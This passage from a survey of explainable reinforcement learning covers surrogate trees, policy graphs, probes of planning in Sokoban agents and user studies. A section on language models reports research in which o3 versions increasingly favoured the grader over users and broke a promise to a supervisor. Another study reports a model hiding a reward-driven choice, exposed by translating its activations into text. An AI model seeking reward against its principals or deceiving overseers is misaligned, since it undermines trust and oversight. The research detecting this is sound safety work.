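Classifier errors also lower the performance of a policy built on concepts. In cartpole, policies whose classifiers were 85 per cent accurate scored no more than 43 out of 100. With 95 per cent accuracy, three concepts were enough to reach 77. In Sreedharan and colleagues' method, a bad classifier harms only the explanation, because the agent never uses the concepts to act.

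## Describing a whole policy with rules, trees, programs or graphs

Methods for describing an agent's whole policy also differ in whether the agent uses the readable model to act. Some fit a surrogate policy, a simpler model that imitates the trained network, while the network still chooses the actions. Others train a readable policy from the start and use it to choose the actions. Because the readable policy is the agent's actual policy, it can't misdescribe the agent as a surrogate can, but it may perform worse.

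### Logical summaries of when an agent acts

Hayes and Shah published an early surrogate for robot controllers in 2017. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach. People first write predicates, which are true-or-false statements like the concepts in Sreedharan and colleagues' method. A program then records the agent's states and actions, translates each state into predicates, and counts how often the agent takes each action in each translated state and which state follows. The result is a policy graph, with the translated states as nodes and the observed frequencies on the arrows.

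If a user asks when the taxi picks up the passenger, the program gathers the states in which the taxi does this and looks for a short expression that is true in those states and false in the others. The answer might be "when the taxi is on the passenger's square and the passenger is not aboard". The graph can also show what the agent will do in a given situation, or why it did something unexpected.

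These answers cover only the next action and leave out goals. People also have to write the predicates. Tongtong Liu and colleagues (2023) used a decision tree to select them instead, but the resulting threshold for "sugar high" may be arbitrary and mean little to a reader.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the agent on 95 per cent of steps and its errors are independent. The chance that it agrees on every step of a 50-step episode is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent.

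| Agreement per step | All of 50 steps | All of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If they all fall in one unusual kind of episode, the surrogate may match the other episodes perfectly. Some errors are harmless, such as going east instead of south at Red when both routes to Blue are equally short.

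Other errors lead to more errors. Suppose the taxi always breaks the tie at Red by going south, and someone trains a surrogate on recordings of it. The recordings never show the taxi one square east of Red with a passenger for Blue. If the surrogate goes east by mistake, it has no example of how to act there. In the worst case, it never recovers and gets every later step wrong. With a 5 per cent chance of a first mistake at each step, it would then be wrong on about 32 of 50 steps on average, compared with 2.5 if the errors were independent.

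Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, measured how often decision trees agree with the deep Q-networks they imitate. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether the paddle is left of a certain point, and gives an action at the end of each branch. A program first converted the screen into sprites (connected patches of one colour) with their positions and velocities. The table shows results for five of the 13 games, on episodes the trees had not trained on. With sticky actions, the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. The last column is calculated as if errors were independent.

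| Game | Agreement, no sticky actions | Agreement, sticky actions | All of 50 steps, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4% | 98.5% | 47% |
| Breakout | 98.2% | 96.3% | 15% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 83.6% | 0.01% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% | almost 0 |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 76.2% | almost 0 |

The figures with sticky actions are more informative. Without sticky actions, the new episodes differ from the training episodes only in how long the player waits at the start, so a tree can score well by memorising sequences from training. That would explain why agreement in Space Invaders falls so far when the game becomes less predictable.

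Agreement doesn't show that the tree and the network choose actions for the same reasons. Sieusahai and Guzdial therefore replaced the features of the sprites that most influenced a surrogate made of 100 trees. The network changed its action in 72 per cent of cases on average, which suggests that it relies on those sprites too. But they didn't test how often it changes its action when less important sprites change, so the network may simply be sensitive to any large alteration.

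### Trees that concentrate on costly mistakes

DAgger, a method from 2011, deals with unfamiliar states by running the current surrogate and recording the action the trained network would take in each state the surrogate reaches. It adds these examples to the training data and trains the surrogate again. The surrogate that went east from Red would then get an example of what to do next.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add weights for the cost of a mistake. Their algorithm, VIPER, picks training examples in proportion to

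$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of following the network's policy from $s$. Suppose that pushing a cart left or right is worth 100 or 99 points in one state, and 100 or 5 in another, where the pole is about to fall. The weights are 1 and 95, so the tree sees the second state far more often and spends its branches on getting it right.

VIPER's weight for each state depends on the worst action available there, which can make the weight uninformative. In the taxi world without discounting, every state allows a wrong pickup or putdown with the same penalty, and no other action is worse. All 500 states therefore get the same weight, and VIPER has no advantage over DAgger.

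Bastani and colleagues construct a task that shows why an imitator's agreement with the best policy can be misleading. The best policy earns $T$ points in $T$ steps. One imitator disagrees with it on a share of steps that shrinks as $T$ grows, yet earns nothing. Another disagrees on a large share of steps but scores less than one point below the best policy. Plain imitation would choose the first imitator, while the weighted version chooses the second.

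They also prove that the loss from weighted imitation grows in proportion to $T$ if the surrogate is accurate in critical states, while the guarantee for DAgger can grow with $T^2$. The proof doesn't cover decision trees because their training error lacks the required form, so VIPER itself is a heuristic.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and scored perfectly on cartpole, a simplified version of Pong, and Atari Pong with object positions instead of pixels. They were about a tenth the size of DAgger's trees. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify. For the simplified Pong, they used a solver to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. The solver found one. After they lengthened the paddle slightly, it proved that the tree never loses. However, a tree with hundreds of nodes can be too long for a person to read even if a solver can check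 it easily.

Later work extended VIPER or tried to improve on it. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts it to several agents acting together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) trains a tree policy from the start instead of imitating a network, because imitation works badly when no tree comes close to the network.

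A more recent approach splits the description into smaller trees. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain a shield, a program that blocks actions too likely to break a safety rule. A single tree for the shield would be too large to read, partly because the shield often allows several actions in one state. They use one small tree to sort states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe, and a second to show which actions the shield allows in a given kind of state.

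In their example, a vehicle 4 metres from an obstacle must brake. The first tree classifies distances between 3 and 10 metres as critical, and the second allows only braking when the distance is below 5 metres. If the user asks why, a third tree shows that after one more step at the same speed, even braking would not prevent a collision. This answers the question about the future that an ordinary decision tree leaves open, but it explains only the shield, not how the agent chooses among the allowed actions.

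### Programs found with a network's help

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for a policy written in a small programming language. The user supplies a sketch that limits the search to certain kinds of program. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allows "if" statements that switch between standard controllers, each of which steers a quantity towards a target.

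Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly, because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically. Verma and colleagues first train a network to drive, then look for programs with similar outputs. At each round, the search tries programs similar in structure to the current one and tunes their numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big\|e(h) - e_{\mathcal{N}}(h)\big\|,$$

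where $e$ is the program, $e_{\mathcal{N}}$ the network and $\mathcal{H}$ a set of sensor histories. It then drives with the new program and adds the histories it encounters, as DAgger does. Otherwise the set might contain no advice for a car that is about to hit a wall, since the network never gets into that position. The search stops when the reward no longer rises.

One program it found controls the accelerator using only two of 29 sensors, engine speed $r$ and position on the track. It computes

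$$3.97\,(g - r_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(g - r_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t),$$

where the target $g$ is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40, the output is about 0.16 near the centre line and 0 elsewhere. A reader can calculate exactly what the program will do. The reason for it is less clear. On the simulator's usual scale, where 1 marks the edge of the track, the car would rarely be within 0.001 of the centre, so the first target may hardly ever apply.

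The programs could complete a lap but didn't perform as well as the networks. However, the programs drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise, and transferred better to new tracks. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) continued this work on the same simulator. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) revisits the racing programs and two other tasks, and argues that the usual tests understate how well programs generalise.

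### Rules learned from recorded decisions

Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) apply it to recordings of trained agents. They write predicates for the task, use them to describe each recorded state, and mark the action the agent took as correct and the others as incorrect. A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits these examples.

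In their warehouse task, two robots share an 11-by-10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which are ready for delivery at any time. Each robot sees three squares in every direction and can go forward, turn left, turn right, or load or unload a shelf. One robot's policy came out as ten rules. They include:

- Go forward if you are carrying nothing and a good shelf is at most one square to the north.
- Turn right if you are carrying a good shelf and a delivery point is at least one square to the east.
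- Go forward if you are carrying a good shelf and another robot is to the east.

Veronese and colleagues describe the rules as readable and apparently meaningful, but the rules account for little of what the robots do. The main measure, the activation rate, is how often the rules recommend a given action when the agent takes it. Over ten training runs, it rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. Choosing among the four actions at random would match the agent 25 per cent of the time.

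Even 30 per cent may overstate the rules' fidelity, because the activation rate doesn't fall when the rules also recommend other actions. A rule set that recommended all four actions in every state would score 100 per cent. A better test would measure how often the rules recommend only the agent's action.

Veronese and colleagues attribute the low rates for movement to the robot having many ways to achieve the same result. For example, three left turns have the same effect as one right turn. Loading has only one purpose, and its rate was much higher. Another possible cause is that the predicates omit the direction the robot faces. If "north" is a compass direction, the predicates don't determine whether going forward will bring the robot closer to the shelf.

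The rates for separate actions may still help identify which parts of a policy the rules capture. The loading rules held up better than the movement rules in larger warehouses with fewer deliverable shelves. The rates were higher in a second task, in which two agents guard a target from an adversary. The two guards' rules differed from each other almost as much as a guard's rules differed from the adversary's, possibly because each guard covered a different landmark.

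The choice of predicates also limits comparisons between agents. In *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024) extracted rules from deep Q-networks and a hand-written logical agent in Wumpus World, a small cave with gold, pits and a monster. The agents had similar success rates but largely different rules. However, the logical agent keeps a record of which squares it has visited and which may be dangerous, while the decision trees used to extract the rules use only the current situation. Two trees can also represent the same behaviour with different tests. Comparing two trees trained on the same agent would show how much of the difference comes from the extraction.

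### Dividing the states into regions

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) describes a policy as a set of regions, each with its own simple formula for the action. Every region has a centre, and a state belongs to the region with the nearest centre. The formula is a weighted sum of the state's features plus a constant.

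The method starts with one region and fits its formula to 100 recorded episodes of the trained agent. It then uses the agent's critic to estimate how good the formula's actions are. States far from the centre whose actions get the lowest values become candidates for new regions. The method groups these states, adds centres, and refits all the formulas. Deproost and colleagues ran the method 20 times on each of four control tasks and compared it with a version that places new centres at random.

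| Task | Original return | Return with critic | Regions with critic | Return with random centres | Regions with random centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

Using the critic cuts the number of regions by about half to two-thirds, usually with little effect on return. But its criterion doesn't distinguish bad actions from bad states. If a lander is about to crash whatever it does, even the best action has a low value, and adding a region there wouldn't help. Subtracting the value of the formula's action from the value of the agent's action would isolate the formula's mistakes, much as VIPER's weights measure how much a mistake could reduce the return.

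MountainCar shows how readable a small result can be. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb the hill on the right. In one run with three regions, the force in the middle region is

$$-1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567,$$

where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity. At $x=-0.5$, near the bottom, this pushes the car left unless it is already moving right faster than about 0.016. In the region to the right, the force is always 1, which pushes the car up to the goal.

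The description grows quickly in harder tasks. Each LunarLander region takes 26 numbers to describe, eight for its centre and nine for each of two controls, so 56 regions take about 1,450. BipedalWalker takes about 14,500, and the return still falls by 28 per cent.

Deproost and colleagues report returns, but not how often the surrogate takes nearly the same action as the agent. The original network might earn a similar return in a different way, so their results are stronger evidence that the regions can control the task than that they explain the network.

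### Adding intentions to a policy graph

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, extend Hayes and Shah's approach beyond the next action. The user proposes a "desire", which is an action in a certain kind of state, such as delivering soup at the counter. The intention value $I_d(s)$ is the probability that the agent will fulfil desire $d$ starting from state $s$. The program calculates it from the graph by adding up the probabilities of all paths that end in the desired action:

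$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}(s,d)} P(\tau)\,P(a_d \mid s_\tau),$$

where $\mathcal{T}(s,d)$ contains the paths from $s$ to a state where the desired action $a_d$ counts, and $s_\tau$ is the last state on path $\tau$.

The program attributes an intention to the agent when this probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent spends 40 per cent of its time in states where the probability is 0.9, 30 per cent in states where it is 0.6, and the rest in states where it is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the program attributes an intention 70 per cent of the time, and the agent should fulfil it in 77 per cent of those cases. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases the expected fulfilment rate to 90 per cent but leaves the agent's behaviour unexplained 60 per cent of the time.

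Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. The predicates record what each agent is holding, the state of the pots, the direction to each item and the partner's position. With one pot, they allow almost four million combinations, though most can't occur in such a small kitchen. In one layout, the graphs showed that of two agents trained together, one only cooked and the other only served.

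In one state, an agent holds a dish in front of finished soup, but its intention to deliver is only 0.505. It plans to pick up the soup, go right, go down and deliver, and the value rises to 0.82, 0.89 and 1 along the way. The starting value is low because the partner is near the dishes and often takes one. The partner then can't cook, and the first agent often lets it serve instead.

The intention value is a forecast of behaviour, so a high value doesn't mean that the outcome is the agent's goal, and the same is true of belief maps. For example, a taxi carrying a passenger from Red to Blue by a shortest route always drives east from the middle square of the grid. If a user proposed that move as a desire, its intention value would be 1, even though the move is only a step on the way to Blue.

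The forecasts also depend on the predicates. If these merge two different situations, the graph can join the start of one episode to the end of another and produce a path the agent never takes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the same graph to produce the intentions and to calculate how reliable they are, so their measure can't reveal this error. Checking how often the agent fulfils its attributed intentions in new episodes could reveal it. The graph also can't show what would follow an action that was never observed.

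Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes applying these graphs to real driving data, with desires such as halting at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. She points out that the intention value does not separate what the agent chooses from what is possible. A value of 0.5 could belong to a taxi that always heads for Blue but gets there only half the time, or to one that could always get there but heads for it only half the time. She proposes also calculating the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire, though this work is still in progress. That value would be 0.5 for the first taxi and 1 for the second.

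### Replacing the network with a readable policy

A readable policy that performs well enough could replace the network. Its description would then be correct by definition, and the problem of fidelity over long episodes would disappear. A surrogate, such as VIPER's tree for Pong, can also replace the network it was built to explain. Its disagreements with the network are then no longer errors in an explanation, and they matter only if they affect its performance.

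Describing a whole policy in a readable form is a good option for small control tasks. VIPER's trees matched their networks on cartpole and Pong, and three to six regions were nearly enough for MountainCar. However, Verma and colleagues' racing programs performed worse than networks, and performance on BipedalWalker dropped a lot even with more than 100 regions. These results don't rule out better readable policies, but for now choosing a readable policy can mean giving up performance.

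Nearly all these methods also need inputs that already mean something to people, such as speed and joint angles from a robot's sensors. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since verification usually needs a model of the task in such terms anyway. But a camera supplies only pixels, which must first be translated into such terms, and mistakes in translation harm the policy, as they did in Raman and colleagues' tests. Even simple translations can go wrong. In Breakout, Sieusahai and Guzdial's program treated the ball and paddle as a single new kind of object when they touched, because they have the same colour.

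A policy in readable form may still be too long or obscure to understand. Sieusahai and Guzdial acknowledge that they don't know whether people can use their trees in practice, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues ran no study with people either.

Rules and trees also describe what the agent does but not what it expects to happen next. A taxi's policy might be a tree with the rule "go north if the passenger is at Red and the taxi is one square south of it". Nothing in that tree represents the delivery at Blue, so a reader would still have to run a simulation to find out what comes next.

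## Tests for plans and goals inside trained networks

A trained network may contain more information about the future than a tree fitted to its behaviour. Yau and colleagues showed that Q-values alone can leave an agent's expected route ambiguous. But a network also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and some of them might encode the route.

### Reading a plan square by square

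Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a route in an agent that plays Sokoban. In their version, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. It can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to search. It learned from 250 million moves.

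The network has a memory with the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact can be up, down, left, right or never.

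They tested this with probes, which are small models trained to read a given fact from activations. A probe takes the 32 numbers $g$ for one square and computes a score for each value $k$,

$$\ell_k = w_k^{\top} g,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights. The value with the highest score is the prediction. To get training data, Bush and colleagues ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and labelled each square with what the agent went on to do there.

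A probe with only 160 weights can hardly compute a route by itself. Probes trained on the raw board instead of the activations did far worse, but this is a weak baseline. The contents of one square reveal little about the routes that cross it, while the activations for that square can contain information from the whole board. The result shows that the network encodes information about its future moves, but not that it uses this information.

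Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions look like a plan. The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, although some paths have a gap. During the first few updates, the paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the arrows first follow an obvious but blocked route, then switch to a longer one. Forward simulation would show only the longer route.

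These pictures are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured how the plans change. They made the agent wait five moves at the start of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behavior improved over those updates. Early arrows are therefore best read as a plan that the network may still revise.

### Changing the plan to change the route

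A probe might be able to read the displayed score from an Atari agent's activations even if the score had no influence on its moves. To find out whether a network uses a fact, an investigator has to change the fact inside the network and watch what the agent does. In CoinRun, researchers did this by removing a feature. Bush and colleagues instead wrote a new value into the memory by adding the probe's weights to the activations for a square:

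$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent takes the short one if left alone. They then added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels the agent had to walk the long route, and in the other it had to push a box along it. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

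| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network uses the arrows. The researchers supplied only one arrow on the long route, and the agent produced the rest. In the published examples, the decoded plan also changed to follow the long route. The random weights sometimes worked too, possibly because any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success varied widely between sets.

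The test has limits. Bush and colleagues reapplied the "never" weights at every step, so the results don't show that one edit can permanently change a plan. The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved during training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well. This fits their account, but many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

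### A plan in individual channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another Sokoban network with the same design and didn't need probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many stand for a single direction. If a "right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will go right. They call 59 of the channels path channels because together these hold the plan. They could not label another 21.

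To test the labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute those channels from its latest observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The number of channels erased therefore does not fully explain the difference between the two groups.

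They also changed activations to make the agent take a different next move, and compared the channels with probes from earlier work:

| What they changed | Success using channels | Success using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

A fair conclusion is that a probe can give weight both to channels that affect behaviour and to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues go further. They conclude that because probes give weight to the merely correlated channels, the representation they find predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it. The figures for agent movement support this, but those for box movement are too close to do so, and Bush and colleagues were able to change whole routes using probe weights.

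Because each path channel has a plain meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could follow how the network builds a plan. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets, and fixed patterns of weights then extend these marks one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

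In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first with similar strength, but within two moves the network had settled on going down first. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. The preference for down came from a small bias in the weights, not from any advantage of the route.

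### What activations add to a Q-value

The two routes in that level have the same value, so the value alone could not predict which one the agent would take, but the path channels could. This doesn't contradict the value ambiguity theorem, which covers only values, not activations.

However, a probe can only find this extra information if the agent represents it. A taxi agent with a Q-table has no activations to probe. A deep Q-network has them, but it could learn to turn screens into estimates of total reward without representing the steps in between. The Sokoban network's memory and repeated updates suit it to building routes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

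A plan in the activations also gives slightly different information from a belief map. Yau and colleagues' belief maps are meant to show which future visits went into a Q-value, while the Sokoban arrows show which moves the network is preparing to make. The two would coincide if the network calculated its value estimate from the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest, as a likely explanation rather than a finding, that it does so by counting the active squares, since every move deducts 0.1 points.

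The agent tends to take the shorter of two routes because the marks in its path channels extend only a few squares at each update, so a short path usually connects a box to its target first. The channels don't weaken as a route gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Someone who looked only at the rewards would explain that the shorter route loses fewer points, which is a good reason to choose it, but the network doesn't compare the points.

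Probing also depends on guessing the right concept. Bush and colleagues chose facts about single squares because in Sokoban what happens on a square depends on its neighbours. If the network had stored its plan as an ordered list of boxes to move, their probes might have found much less, so a failed probe doesn't prove that there is no plan. Sreedharan and colleagues' method has the same problem when the user's list of concepts leaves out the one that matters. Inspecting every channel by hand relies less on a prior guess, but it is practical only for a small network whose memory looks like the board.

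### What a language model pursues

Many language models now also learn by reinforcement. The model writes an answer or carries out a task on a computer, and an automated grader scores the result. The state includes all the text so far, so researchers can't draw the model's plan as arrows on a small board. They have instead asked more broadly whether the model is trying to do what its users and developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

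A model that seeks reward and a model that tries to do what its developers want behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary observation can't distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two aims by changing what the model believes about the grader, where a "belief" is a claim that the model has absorbed and acts on. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe only these preferences and never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

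Suppose the model uses a feature, such as double quotes, in a share $p$ of its answers when it has learned that the grader wants the feature and the other party wants the opposite, and in a share $q$ when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Each term is a logit, which keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. Two parties are necessary because a model that learns only that graders like double quotes may infer that users like them too. It would then switch to double quotes even if it followed only users' preferences.

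Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some tasks, but results were mixed on others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

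The next test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other condition swapped these preferences. The last column shows the results of applying the formula above to the published rates.

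| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents. The large gap therefore comes mostly from how honest it became after learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

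To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tested whether the measure identified that party. It usually did, and the one exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. Someone who didn't know how that model had been trained might have concluded that it was seeking reward. Comparing versions of one model is safer, since any bias in the documents affects all versions alike.

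The test supports the claim that changing the model's beliefs about the grader changes what it does. But the evidence consists of rates over hundreds of runs, so it can't establish why the model broke a particular promise. It also doesn't show whether the grader's approval is the model's final goal or a means to another goal. The o3 results come from a single training run.

### Translating activations into text

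A model's written reasoning sometimes explains a single choice, but the model can also act on a reason it never writes down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this is becoming a bigger problem. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted its focus from a complete account of how networks work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including ways to monitor activations directly.

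One such approach produces a description of the activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns a list of activations $h$ into a text $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

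$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the model that rebuilds them. A text that carries more information about the activations allows a better reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require the investigator to name a concept in advance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method that translates activations into text and back to look for planning in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the translated text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this plan affected the ending, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between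 them to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. It might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan.

Another experiment avoids that problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the translated text did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and applied the difference at a single point in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence that the text had captured why the model chose an even number, because the edit replaced a reason rather than an answer. The experiment also tests a belief about reward within one prompt,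 without the retraining that Højmark and colleagues need.

Many details in the translated texts are false. In the couplet experiment, the texts quoted earlier lines that didn't exist. The rate of false claims about the model's input stayed roughly the same throughout training, as expected, since training rewards accurate reconstruction and not truth. A wrong detail on the right subject can still help to rebuild the activations. When claims were deleted one at a time, the reconstruction suffered most from losing true ones, but it suffered more from losing false claims on a related subject than from losing unrelated ones. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in the input were right more often than those that appeared once.

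These error rates cover only claims that the researchers could check against the input. Claims about the model's reasons can't be checked that way, so they need separate evidence. For example, a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The translated text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method that traces influence through the network supported this, showing that the earlier answer affected the report more than the tool's answer did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the translations to generate hypotheses that other, possibly more resource-intensive, methods can test.

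## Studies of whether explanations help people

Tracing influence through a network can test whether an explanation is true, but researchers need to study people to learn whether it helps anyone understand the agent. Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on explaining agents and found that only 16 included a user study, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

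### What researchers can measure

Participants' opinions are the easiest evidence to collect, such as which explanation they prefer or how well they think they understand the agent. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that opinions alone can't show that an explanation works, and that researchers should also measure what people can do with it.

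| Measure | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Chooses between explanations | Shows what people like, not what helps them |
| Felt understanding | Rates their own understanding or confidence | The rating can be wrong |
| Next action | Predicts the agent's next move | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term aims |
| Goal | Picks the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents with different rewards |
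| Counterfactual | Finds a change to the state that would change the action | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
| Task performance | Does the task, alone or with the agent | People may succeed without the explanation |
| Time | Answers or finishes as fast as they can | Very noisy |

People can prefer an explanation and feel that they understand it without improving on other measures, because they can judge whether it is clear and plausible but often not whether it is correct. "The taxi goes north because that is the best way to serve its passenger" is easy to follow and hard to dispute, but the same reason could be given for any move, so it doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings may depend heavily on who answers and how the researchers word the question.

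*XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human evaluation can reward persuasiveness. Its tests for comparing explanation methods therefore measure properties of the explanations themselves, such as fidelity and stability. However, an accurate explanation that nobody can use could still score well.

Tests of what people can do also have flaws. If an explanation states the agent's next action, asking people to predict that action only tests whether they read the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, since people may do well by guessing or because they already know the game.

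### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One agent earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The last lost points for every step it survived, so it tried to die quickly. The researchers showed 100 people, recruited online, situations from the game with an explanation of what the agent would do or why, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

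- a video of the agent playing on from a similar situation during its training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the agent's expected reward at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence naming the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Overall confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.48 |
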